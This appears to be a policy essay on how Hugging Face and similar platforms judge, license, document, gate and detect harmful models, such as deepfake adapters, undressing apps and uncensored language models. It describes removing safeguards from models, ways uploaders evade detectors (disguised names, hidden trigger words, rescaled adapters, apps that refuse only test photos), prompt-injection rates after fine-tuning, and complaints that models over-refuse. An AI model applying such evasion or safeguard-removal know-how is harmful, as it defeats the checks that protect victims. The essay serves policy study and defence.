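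A platform can judge a model by what its maker built it to do. The evidence is the training pictures, the captions stored in some adapter files, the base model an adapter needs, and the other files stored with it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) describes an adapter for making videos of a young actress. Its file name wasn't explicit, but the uploader had stored it among many others clearly meant for pornography. This test catches tools with a narrow purpose, even when their descriptions are innocent. It reveals little about general models, which are built for many purposes. The purpose of a narrow model can also be ambiguous. As 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out, a model of a real person produces sexual pictures only if someone asks for them.

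Judging a model by its advertising takes much less work. Moderators need only the title, tags, description and sample pictures, and they can quote the offending words to the uploader. This method catches uploaders who want an audience, and they probably do a large share of the harm, since few unskilled users will find a tool that nobody advertises. But it misses anyone who learns to write a bland description, so a platform that checks only the advertising rewards uploaders for hiding what their models do.

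Keywords also produce false alarms. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 17,727 candidates by searching Hugging Face for 55 terms and for everything posted by 15 prolific uploaders. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, then sorted the results and rejected about 30% of them as unrelated to removing safeguards.

Somebody has to run a model to learn what it can do. This catches disguised models, and for some harms it takes only one request. But a harmful ability can be too common to justify refusing every model that has it. Most of the leading image editors that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested would undress a woman on request, so a platform that refused all such models would lose most of the good ones. Other harms are harder to test for. Finding out whether a language model can write a working exploit takes specialists, a safe set of target computers and many attempts, and a model that fails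 may succeed for someone who tries harder. The result for an adapter also depends on which base model the tester chooses.

Finally, a platform can look at what people have done with the model, for which it needs complaints from victims, police reports, outside research or the requests that users type into hosted apps. This is the only test that catches harms nobody foresaw, but it usually works only after somebody has been harmed, and it misses most of what people do with downloaded copies on their own computers. Gorwa and Veale propose "evidence packs", standard forms that would tell people what proof to send when they report a model's dangerous abilities or its misuse elsewhere. Such forms help only if the platform takes complaints seriously. Civitai staff, for example, announced a contest for the best imitation of an artist's style in reply to his complaint about a model that imitated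 it.

A platform also has to weigh evidence of misuse against ordinary use. Suppose that people use a popular image editor a million times a month and 1% of those uses are abusive, while an obscure app has 1,000 uses, of which 900 are abusive. The editor produces 10,000 abusive pictures and the app 900. Yet refusing the app would take away only 100 harmless uses, while refusing the editor would take away 990,000. The platform should refuse the app and make the editor's owner add a filter.

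### Hugging Face's rules and its practice

Hugging Face's content policy mixes all these tests without specifying which one decides a case. The current version is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, an online archive of company rules, began tracking the text in May 2026 on its page *Hugging Face Content Policy* and had recorded no change by its last capture that October.

ConductAtlas records a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", which depends on the content's purpose. The policy's next sentence bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". A weights file doesn't attempt anything, so this second ban could cover only actual malware, or it could cover any model able to write malware, including most strong coding models. ConductAtlas also records a rule against sexual content "created without explicit consent",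 which applies more clearly to a finished picture than to an adapter that could produce one.

One rule does address how a model could be used, requiring users to take appropriate steps before uploading anything to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this a duty on Australian users, and Hugging Face has changed its terms under pressure from Australia. The company also reserves the right to moderate other content, with consent as "a core value", according to ConductAtlas. That clause is probably the best basis for refusing an adapter made to depict an actress without her consent. Hugging Face can already refuse nearly every model discussed here, but uploaders and victims can learn little from the policy about whether it will.

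In practice, much of the enforcement has depended on who complains. After Civitai's ban, a few users copied much of its collection of celebrity adapters to Hugging Face. One adapter, made for sexual pictures of an actress with a teenage appearance, had been there for almost five months when Transformer found it in July 2025. The journalists sent Hugging Face the addresses of every model they had reviewed. The company removed some, left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. Its spokeswoman asked people to report anything else they found. Hugging Face's policy clearly forbids sexual content involving minors, so unclear wording can't fully explain how the company enforced it.

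Staff have sometimes asked the owners of hosted apps for changes before refusing anything. In *Illegal or restricted content* (no-mad), a message to the owner of an app that had drawn several reports, a staff member accepted that the owner might not control how people used it but asked for guardrails against restricted content. That is a sensible first step for a tool with many honest users, but it does little about apps whose owners have not yet received a complaint. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what review an app goes through before it becomes public. She also asked it to explain its reported view that it cannot technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Even if platform-wide filtering and scanning are impossible, Hugging Face can still test the most popular image apps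 and switch off those that undress people.

### Whether to host uncensored models

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face were tagged as uncensored, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* used a search that did not rely on tags and found 12,360 repositories, though about two-thirds of these are compressed copies and only 3,471 are original uncensored models.

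An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. It also reports that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of them as violating its policy, based on their "Not For All Audiences" label. This seems to misread the label, which Hugging Face describes as a guide for audiences. The label can be added to a model's own description to keep people from seeing violent or sexual content they didn't ask for, and it does not show that the model broke a rule.

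In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other models on the site in November, with descriptions that promised no restrictions but did not mention attacks. One of them, by the uploader's own account, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Advertising alone does not seem to explain the removal, because other people's models that openly advertised offensive hacking were still there too, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one and not the others, though somebody may have reported the one it removed.

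People who defend hosting such models point out that ordinary models refuse too much. A nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal, or a novelist who wants a convincing poisoner, may get a lecture. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls them censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 蕃新聞's *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the article. He is in a position to hear from many users, but he has an interest in the answer, and neither article gives figures.

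Security work provides a more specific argument, because testers have to write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and ordinary models may refuse to help them. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, worries about uncensored models but accepts that they help professionals investigate flaws. Defenders also increasingly rely on AI in general. *We Used AI to Catch the First Confirmed AI Agent Breach* (Gil, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used it to detect and analyse a break-in to its own systems in July 2026. That case shows that defenders need capable models, but not that the models have to be uncensored.

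Woodward grants that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed, which he calls "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the security firm Sophos found an uncensored AI service for sale by subscription on a hacking forum. Criminals will pay for such a tool, so a free one is worth something to them, but they also have suppliers that no model-sharing platform controls.

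Uncensored models also reach people who did not look for them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that build in an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology quoted in 蕃新聞's summary, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks and says that whoever releases such a model loses control of it.

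Uncensored models should not be treated as a single group, as both sides tend to do. The complaint about excessive refusals applies to all users, and it is a good reason to host a small model that can tell the novelist nothing a library couldn't. The security argument applies to professional testers. It supports giving them access to powerful uncensored models, but it does not require the platform to give the same files to anonymous strangers. Woodward's worry is most serious for models that can write working exploits, which are far fewer than the counts above suggest. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models come to refuse, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for a middle way that lets users adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all its limits.

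### Three models under the four tests

Suppose a moderator is judging three models. The first is a general image editor that runs in a hosted app. The second is an adapter that generates images of a named actress, and its page shows her only in evening dress. The third is an uncensored language model whose description reads "a helpful assistant for research and writing".

| Model | What its maker built it for | How its uploader advertises it | What it can do | How people use it |
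|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image editor | Changing any picture | Removing backgrounds, restoring old photographs | Undress a person on a plain request | Many ordinary edits, many attempts to undress women |
| Actress adapter | Drawing one real woman | Fan art | Sexual pictures of her, with a suitable base model | Mostly unknown after download |
| Uncensored language model | Answering what the original refuses | Research and writing | Depends on the original model | Mostly unknown after download |

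The image editor passes the tests of purpose and advertising and fails the other two. Refusing it would take it away from many people who edit harmless pictures. The platform can instead require the owner to filter uploaded photographs and results, because it runs the app and can switch it off if the owner refuses. The filter will not affect downloaded copies of the editor, but few abusers have the skill to run those.

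The moderator can't learn anything useful about the adapter from its advertising. Testing what it can do won't help much either, because almost any adapter of a real person can produce sexual pictures when combined with a pornographic base model. The purpose test gives a clear answer only if the platform first decides what is wrong with such adapters. If the platform prohibits a sexual purpose, the moderator has to search the captions and neighbouring files for hints, and will often find none. If it instead requires the consent of the person shown, the moderator can ask the uploader for proof. The consent rule is easier to apply and protects more women, but it also removes harmless fan art and, unless the platform makes an exception, satirical models of politicians.

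The language model is the hardest of the three to judge, because its description looks harmless and outsiders can't see how people use it. Its maker built it to answer requests that the original refuses, but most of those answers might be harmless, so the platform can decide only by looking at the model's abilities. It can host the model if the original has no dangerous abilities. If the original can build working exploits and reliably refuses requests for them, the platform should refuse the modified model or restrict who can download it.

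Testing every uncensored upload this way would be far too expensive. A platform could instead test each powerful original model once, or use the results that government institutes publish, and apply the same decision to all uncensored versions of that model, including the compressed copies that make up most of the total. This works only while moderators can tell which original a model came from, and an uploader can avoid the rule by leaving the original's name blank in the description.

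## Attaching conditions to a model: licences, documentation and access gates

Instead of refusing a model, a platform can host it on conditions. A licence sets out what people may do with the model. Documentation describes where it came from and how it behaves, and an access gate requires people to accept terms or identify themselves before they download it. All three take little effort to add, and developers already use them widely. But many people use a derivative they got from someone else, so the conditions matter only if they stay attached as the model is modified and shared.

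### What a licence can require

Copyright law normally forbids copying a work without its owner's permission. A licence gives that permission to everyone in advance, usually with conditions, and anyone who breaks the conditions may lose the permission.

Most openly shared models use Apache 2.0 or MIT, two licences written for software. Both let anyone use, alter, sell and pass on the model for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The main difference is that MIT does not mention patents, while Apache expressly lets users rely on the contributors' patents and withdraws this right from anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent.

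Neither licence restricts what people do with the model, and the standard definition of open source does not allow such restrictions. Some developers therefore publish a separate list of forbidden uses, called an acceptable use policy. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that such a policy rarely works alongside Apache, because Apache already grants broad rights without any such condition. Alibaba, for example, releases most Qwen models under Apache, but the model cards do not mention the usage policy on its website.

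Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) forbid specific uses of a model. The best-known example, released with the image model Stable Diffusion, lets people use, alter and share the model free of charge but forbids a list of uses that includes giving medical advice. Anyone who shares the model or a derivative must include the same restrictions in their own terms and provide a copy of the licence. Those who share a derivative can otherwise choose its terms freely. Recipients have the same duty when they pass it on, so in principle the restrictions reach every later derivative.

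RAIL licences differ in what they forbid. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) identified 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but other restrictions appear in only some. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that the wording varies too. Someone who merges two models may therefore have to comply with two different sets of restrictions.

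These licences spread quickly and then appear to have become less common. In September 2022, according to Gorwa and Veale, 0.54% of Hugging Face's model repositories used the open version of RAIL. By January 2024, RAIL licences covered 24.0% of the models that had any licence. In the 2025 study, their share was 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. The studies may have counted differently, but a real decline is plausible because popular model families such as Qwen, Mistral and Microsoft's Phi use open-source licences.

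### Who can enforce it

Normally, only the rights owner can sue over a breach of a licence. If a clinic uses a model for diagnosis when the model's licence forbids it, and misses a patient's cancer, the patient may have a negligence claim against the clinic, but she can't enforce the licence. The developer could enforce it in one of two ways.

Copyright is more powerful than contract because it applies to anyone who copies the model, whether or not they agreed to the licence. A court can order the person to stop and award damages, though a loss is hard to prove when the model was given away free. American courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences on this basis, but Chae and colleagues point out that no court has settled whether the same applies to model weights. They doubt that copyright covers weights, because it requires a human author and a computer sets the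 weights during training.

The developer can also sue for breach of contract, but must then show that the other side agreed to the terms. Someone who ticked a box before downloading has clearly agreed. Agreement is much harder to prove when the terms were just linked at the bottom of a web page, and Chae and colleagues note that US courts are generally sceptical of terms presented this way. A contract also binds only the people who made it, and someone who gets the model from a third party has usually made no agreement with the developer.

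A developer has to discover a breach before it can enforce a licence. Several licences reserve the developer's right to restrict use of the model by anyone who breaks the terms, but this can't stop a downloaded copy from running.

The most practical remedy is to ask a platform to take the model down for breach of licence. Hugging Face removed the Xi Jinping voice model on this ground. A platform's own terms can require uploaders to respect other people's licences, so it doesn't have to wait for courts to decide whether weights have copyright. The platform can easily see when a derivative's page omits the original's restrictions, but it usually can't see when a clinic using the model has broken them.

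### How often the conditions disappear

Researchers call the weakening of terms from one generation to the next "licence drift". Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones or to "copyleft" licences, which let people alter a work if they share the result on the same terms. Derivatives of Google's Gemma models that changed licence most often switched to Apache or MIT, although Gemma's terms required that every recipient of a derivative get a copy of the original agreement.

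Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, examined 908,449 models with a declared parent or child. About 13% had lost restrictive terms that they should have inherited. The pattern of loss varied with how people made the derived model.

| Type of derivative | Parents with no licence | Derivatives with no licence | Links where a permissive licence replaced a restrictive one |
|---|---|---|---|
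| Adapter | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Merged model | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |
| Compressed model | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |

Users have fewer legal rights to a model with no licence than to a licensed one, because without a licence nobody has permission to copy it. But the next user sees only an empty licence field and doesn't learn about the restriction. A wrongly permissive licence is worse, because users will think any purpose is allowed.

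Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who have spent money and used private data on fine-tuning come to think of the result as their own. Makers of adapters may instead leave the field blank because their files contain none of the original weights. All these figures depend on automatic rules and on the parent models that uploaders declare. Han and colleagues present the figures as signs of risk, not as legal findings.

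More conditions disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for Python code that loads popular Hugging Face models, checked that the code used them, and compared the licences. They found a conflict in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. In most conflicts, a permissive licence had replaced one with use restrictions. Among applications that used a model with such restrictions, only 0.4% kept a licence of the same kind.

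These numbers exaggerate how many programmers broke a licence. The same links produce a conflict rate of only 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules, though those rules were written for ordinary software and ignore many AI-specific terms. The weakness of the 35.5% figure is that many programs contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, not the model itself. A programmer can put an MIT licence on her own code without changing the model's terms, provided those terms still accompany it. The 35.5% is better evidence of how often someone looking at an application would fail to learn of a restriction.

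People also neglect the much lighter conditions of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. Even when a model came with the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice. Keeping a notice takes almost no effort and doesn't restrict how anyone uses the model, so resistance to ethical restrictions can't fully explain licence drift. Many people seem to pick a licence from a menu without opening the text.

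### Model cards and safety cards

A model card is the page that describes a model. On Hugging Face, it starts with a machine-readable header with fields for the licence, parent model, training datasets, languages and task. Below this, the uploader can describe the model's intended uses, test results, biases and limitations in prose. Platforms can use the header to filter models or trace their ancestry, but most of the warnings are in the prose, which is optional.

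Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, checked 378 text-generation models by hand and found that 96% had a missing or wrong critical field. Researchers often cite this finding, and Liu and colleagues quote it as if it covered the whole platform, but the models all came from the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models. The figure also combines very different omissions, since a model counted towards the 96% if it lacked any one of five fields, such as the template for formatting a request.

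Of the sampled models, 28% had no licence and 83% had no reported performance results. Among those that should have named their training data, 77% didn't. When uploaders declared a parent model, they were right 97% of the time, but they left the parent undeclared for almost a third of the models that had one.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They ran an automatic documentation tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. About 73% had a licence and 39% named a dataset. The model-card section of the tool's form covers matters such as limitations and safety risks, and on average the tool could fill in only 19.5% of it. Some of the missing information may have been in prose that the tool failed to recognise.

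Popular models are not reliably better documented. Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The number of downloads did not predict how much safety information a card contained. Chae and colleagues also report that 75% of the cards contained safety information, but this figure is too high because their keyword search counted any word beginning with "capabilit" as a reference to chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. Many cards describe a model's capabilities without mentioning safety.

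Documentation also becomes less detailed as people adapt and re-share models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that around 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A derivative's uploader may link to the parent's page for the details, but that page can disappear. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 127 parent models deleted from Hugging Face each week in spring 2025.

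Even a perfect copy of the parent's card could mislead users, because further training changes how a model behaves. Chen and colleagues tested 19 pairs of models before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and found that the rate at which instructions hidden in a text could hijack the model rose by 16 to 36 percentage points. In 16 pairs where people had trained only an adapter or a similar small part, the typical change was close to zero. The samples are small, but they show why a safety test of the original is weak evidence of how a fine-tuned version will behave.

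Chae and colleagues propose a separate "safety card" to deal with these problems. It asks the developer for three main kinds of information:

- **Ancestry.** The developer names the parent models and also any model whose output served as training material. A model can pick up another's habits this way without containing any of its weights.
- **Alignment history.** This covers how the developer trained the model to behave acceptably, for instance whether people or another AI judged its answers, and whether outsiders tried to make it misbehave.
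- **Safety tests.** The developer reports how the model responded to direct harmful requests, to rephrased ones, to role-play and to gradual pressure over a long conversation. The card also asks how many requests the testers used and who judged the answers.

The results apply only to the version tested, so anyone who fine-tunes the model should rerun the tests and replace the card. The proposal also includes a rewritten Apache licence with an acceptable use policy attached, so that the card, policy and licence no longer contradict each other.

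The safety card would give a platform much better information than most current cards do, especially about a model's ancestry. But Chae and colleagues have not tested it with uploaders. Many people leave the licence field blank even though it takes seconds to fill in, so few hobbyists are likely to complete a form of several pages and repeat a set of safety tests. Developers also have a reason to report flattering results. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the platform as a partial remedy. A platform could start by requiring full safety cards only for the most capable original models, and asking everyone else for the parent model, the licence and a short account of their changes.

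### Access gates

On Hugging Face, a model's owner can choose between two kinds of access gate. With automatic approval, a user logs in, agrees to share a username and email address with the owner, accepts any terms, and gets the file at once. With manual approval, the owner reads each request and accepts or rejects it. The owner can add questions, for example about the user's employer, country or intended use.

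Neither kind normally requires proof of identity. Applicants type in their own answers, so a false name and a new email address may be enough. An owner who approves requests by hand can look up the applicant or require a university email address, but this takes time and excludes people who don't belong to an institution.

Access gates obstruct honest users. Liu and colleagues read 662 Hugging Face discussions, of which 85 were about permission to download, the most common subject for general language models. One user who gave only a name and the affiliation "independent researcher" was refused without explanation. Others waited three or four days for an answer. These complaints came mainly from users of Meta's Llama models, which made up a third of the general language models in the study, so they do not show how common such problems are elsewhere.

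An access gate has no effect once a user has been let through, and a single user can make the model available to everyone by reposting the file on a page without a gate. This is likely to happen with a popular model. If the owner approves 10,000 people and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of reposting the file, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had put the weights on a public file-sharing network.

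A user can undermine an access gate without intending harm. Someone who posts a compressed copy of a gated model without a gate makes that copy available to everyone, and visitors to a hosted app built on it use the model without passing through the gate.

Defenders of access gates accept that gates won't stop a determined person, but claim that a little friction deters casual misuse. Chae and colleagues, for example, recommend several consent steps and some safety information when users download a model. The claim about deterrence is plausible, because the casual users who cause most of the added harm may give up if they have to enter a name and wait a day for approval. But the gate achieves nothing if they click on the next search result instead, as they may.

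None of these studies measured whether gates reduce misuse. Liu and colleagues show that gates delay people, but those people were mostly trying to do legitimate work and cared enough to complain. A platform could test this by gating a random half of a group of similar image-editing apps, then counting abusive requests in both halves and checking whether requests to the open apps rose. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect gates to deter casual users when no open copy is easy to find, and to achieve little otherwise.

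A gate also records which accounts accepted the terms, which is useful even if the gate deters no one. The record gives the developer the evidence of agreement needed for a contract claim. If the model turns up elsewhere, the platform can ask the approved users about it, though with thousands of them it may not know who posted it.

### "No medical diagnosis" over three generations

Suppose a company releases a language model called Heron. The model missed serious illnesses in tests, so the company chooses a RAIL licence that forbids using it for medical diagnosis. The model's page includes the full licence, the model card repeats the condition, and an access gate requires every user to accept it.

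A medical student downloads Heron and fine-tunes it on exam questions about symptoms so that her classmates can practise. She uploads the result, selects "RAIL" from the licence menu and names Heron as the parent model. She doesn't include the licence text, and her training software writes the model card, so her page names a licence but doesn't mention Heron's ban on medical diagnosis. She also doesn't set up an access gate, so people can download her model without accepting any terms.

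A hobbyist merges the student's model with a friendlier medical chatbot that has an Apache licence. The merged model should carry Heron's restriction, because half of it comes from a model that does, but he labels it Apache. Anyone who suspects a problem can still follow the links from his page to the student's and then to Heron's. Ancestry can get much more complicated. Han and colleagues describe a merged Llama model with three declared parents and 19 ancestors in all, including one whose terms prohibited commercial use.

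A third person compresses the merged model to run on laptops and posts it under a new name. He copies the Apache licence label but leaves the parent-model field empty. The new page therefore doesn't show the condition or give readers a way to trace it.

A small clinic finds this version, reads the licence and uses the model to suggest diagnoses, believing that any use is allowed. In law, the hobbyist could not give away rights he did not have. If copyright covers the weights, Heron's maker could still order the clinic to stop if it learned of the use. If copyright doesn't cover them, the company probably has a claim only against the student. She did the least to hide the condition, but she is the only one of the three who accepted the terms at the gate, and she failed to pass them on.

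The platform could have prevented the first two losses. When an uploader names a parent model with use restrictions, the platform can copy the restrictions onto the new page, keep the gate, and reject an Apache label. These steps require no judgement about the model and no new legal power, and uploaders who name a parent nearly always name the right one. The steps would not have helped with the compressed version, because its uploader named no parent. The platform would have had to recognise Heron from the weights.

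## Finding prohibited models among millions

Hugging Face already checks every uploaded file for malware. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scanner examines a repository's files each time its owner changes something. In October 2025, the malware-checking service VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would also appear next to files on the site. Scanning can handle the volume of models, as the title of Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* suggests.

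This scanning works because malware has to contain instructions. Some older model formats can store program code alongside the weights, and the code runs when someone loads the file. A scanner can list the commands in that code and look for ones a model doesn't need, such as a command that sends the user's passwords to another computer. But scanners make mistakes. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code found inside weights is not always malicious, and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that the company's scanner and Hugging Face's labels each flag models that the other passes.

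A model can make nude pictures of a real woman without any such code, using weights like those of a model that draws birds. Platforms therefore need other ways to find these models, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

### Searching names, tags and descriptions

A text search costs almost nothing per model. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight platforms for image models using 99 keywords, such as "nudify", taken from platforms' own rules, and found 42,906 candidates. GPT-5 then read each candidate's page, discarded models that did not clearly generate images from text, and sorted the remaining 28,948 by the harms their pages advertised. It put 23,947 in at least one prohibited category.

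That total includes any model that at least one of seven platforms would prohibit or restrict, so many of the models break no rule where they are hosted. The largest category, sexualised poses and props, has 17,499 models, but only three of the seven platforms restrict it.

When two experts checked a sample of 500 models, GPT-5's harm labels had a precision of 88% (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 94% (the share of the correct labels that it found). The precision is less impressive than it looks because the keyword search had already removed most harmless models, so a classifier that labeled every remaining model prohibited would also have been right most of the time. The recall covers only models that the search had found, and nobody knows how many prohibited models use none of the 99 keywords.

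Uploaders can hide what a model does by disguising names or leaving its page blank. Wang and colleagues read through the names they had collected and found 66 with disguised spellings, such as a digit in place of a letter. A filter can learn these spellings fairly easily, but it can't assess a page that has no text. They also examined 942 Hugging Face repositories that an outside archive uses to store image models. Of these, 62% had no model card and another 18% had an empty one.

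Code words are harder to detect. Many adapters respond to a trigger, a word the user types to make the adapter draw its subject. The trigger can be a meaningless string of letters and digits that the uploader explains in a private chat group, so a moderator who reads the page sees a nonsense word and perhaps a harmless sample picture.

People can also use keyword filters against harmless pages. Four developers pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the pages of 12 models, hoping that anyone who copied a page to a strictly moderated site would trigger that site's filter.

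### Examining training data and sample pictures

A model's training data can reveal its purpose, but only 26 of the 621 prohibited models that Wang and colleagues found on Hugging Face named their datasets in the field provided. In almost all of these, the dataset's subject matched the harm. The makers of 16 models of particular content creators wrote in their descriptions that they had trained on pictures from the person's social media accounts, so a moderator could identify these models just by reading their pages.

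Some training programs also leave a record inside the adapter file. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large platform. About 21% came from a program that records details of the training pictures and how often each caption word appeared. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the length of the training and one trigger word. An uploader can edit or delete either record.

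Africa and colleagues searched the detailed records for signs that someone had hidden an adapter's purpose. One way to hide it is to tie the subject to a rare trigger word and add harmless pictures to the training set, so that the adapter produces harmless images without the trigger. Only 22 of 13,224 adapters showed this combination. Hiding may be that rare, but people who hide an adapter's purpose are also the most likely to delete its record.

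Software can easily check a model's sample pictures for nudity or a famous face. But the uploader chooses the pictures, so they are useful evidence only against someone who advertises the model's harmful use.

### Running test prompts

When a platform tests a model by running it, the result depends on the prompt. A tester who doesn't know which prompts trigger prohibited images may get only harmless ones. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) lists this uncertainty about prompts, along with poor scalability, among the main weaknesses of such tests.

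Pictures from prohibited models are also only somewhat more harmful than those from ordinary models. Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the prohibited models they had found and to 18 of the general models on which these were based. Another AI model rated the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07, while the prohibited ones averaged 3.42 on the harms they advertised, or 3.49 with their trigger words. A cut-off that caught most of the prohibited models would probably catch many general models too.

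*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) argues that such testing can't keep up with uploads, since Civitai alone has reported hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained in a single month. But the computing is probably affordable. Testing 300,000 adapters a month with 50 pictures each, at five seconds a picture, would take about 21,000 hours of processing, or 29 graphics processors running day and night. The harder parts are choosing the prompts and judging 15 million pictures, some of them distressing. When testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), making the test picture can itself be a crime.

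Hosted image editors are much easier to test, because the tester doesn't need to guess a trigger. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, describe the prototype that AI Forensics built in August. It needs only a test photograph and a request to undress the person in it. Software then checks the result in two ways:

- **Sexual content.** One program looks for exposed body parts, or a more general classifier judges the whole picture.
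- **Identity.** A face-recognition program measures whether the face in the result still matches the face in the photograph.

The app fails only if the result is sexual and the face matches. Without the face check, the system would also flag apps that make pornography of invented people, which is not non-consensual imagery.

Most popular image-editing apps can be tested automatically, though less popular ones may differ. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 83% of the 55 most "trending" apps use Gradio, a toolkit that lets another program send requests to almost any app built with it. They were replying to critics of AI Forensics' earlier audit, who had objected that nobody could test these apps automatically because each one runs its owner's code.

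The prototype found "multiple" apps that could undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't report the number or any error rates, so the result shows that automatic testing is possible but not how well it works. They acknowledge that the cut-off for a matching face is arbitrary, and that a nudity detector misses some abuse, such as putting a clothed woman in a sexual pose. The method also can't detect an app that makes sexual pictures of a celebrity from her name alone, because there is no original photograph to compare them with. An app's owner could also cheat by recognising the test photograph and refusing only that one, so the platform would have to change its photographs and requests regularly.

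### Inspecting the weights without making a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues, including staff of the child-safety non-profit Thorn, developed Gaussian probing, which tests a model without producing a picture. An image model normally starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each of many rounds until a picture appears. Gaussian probing gives the model noise but no text, records the numbers in its middle layers during these rounds, and averages them over many samples of noise. It stops before the model turns its result into a picture. A simple classifier then compares the averages with those of adapters whose purpose is known.

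The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai and on adapters made for CSAM, which remained with organisations authorised to handle them. It caught every CSAM adapter for all three base models. Zewe's university news article, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes this as 100% accuracy. But the three models had only 18, 34 and 74 such adapters, and a method that misses 15% of them on average would still catch all 18 about one time in 20.

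The method also wrongly flagged 4.2% of the ordinary adapters for FLUX, the newest of the three base models. About 43,000 of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey were for the FLUX family, so the same error rate would wrongly flag roughly 1,800 of them as trained on CSAM. The method flagged 1.9% of adult FLUX adapters too, but Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of these may really have been trained on CSAM.

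One of their experiments shows how a detector can learn to rely on something other than an adapter's content. On Civitai, adapters for sexual content tend to be larger than others. Their median rank, the width of the two small tables that make up a LoRA adapter, is 64, compared with 32 for other adapters. A classifier that read the raw weights could therefore score well partly by measuring how strongly an adapter changes the model. When the researchers rescaled the adapters to equal strength, which an uploader could also do, the chance that this classifier ranked a random sexual adapter above a random harmless one fell from 92% to 83%. Gaussian probing did not get worse.

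Africa and colleagues read the weights without running the model, so their method doesn't need a graphics processor. In the simplest case, the correction BA that a LoRA adapter adds to a layer equals γwaᵀ, where a and w are lists of numbers and γ is a single number. For an input x, the layer's output then changes by γ(aᵀx)w. The list a determines which inputs trigger the change, γ sets its strength, and w is what the adapter adds to the image being generated. The method calculates the direction of w for each layer and passes these directions to a simple classifier. Picking a new trigger word mainly changes a, and rescaling the adapter changes γ. Neither changes w much, because the adapter needs w to draw its subject.

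The researchers could not lawfully train adapters on abusive pictures, so they trained 300 on harmless synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. The method ranked an adapter from a given age group above one from another group 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For adapters that had learned age only behind a trigger word, this fell to 83% overall but was still 96% for children. When the researchers mixed pictures of children and adults in the training set, the method leaned towards "child" only once children made up about 55% of the set.

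These are good results for a test that takes little compute, but it measures age, not abuse. An adapter that draws a toddler for a picture book should also set it off. Africa and colleagues never tested the combination of children and sexual content, and they withheld details of two further evasion techniques that worked moderately well.

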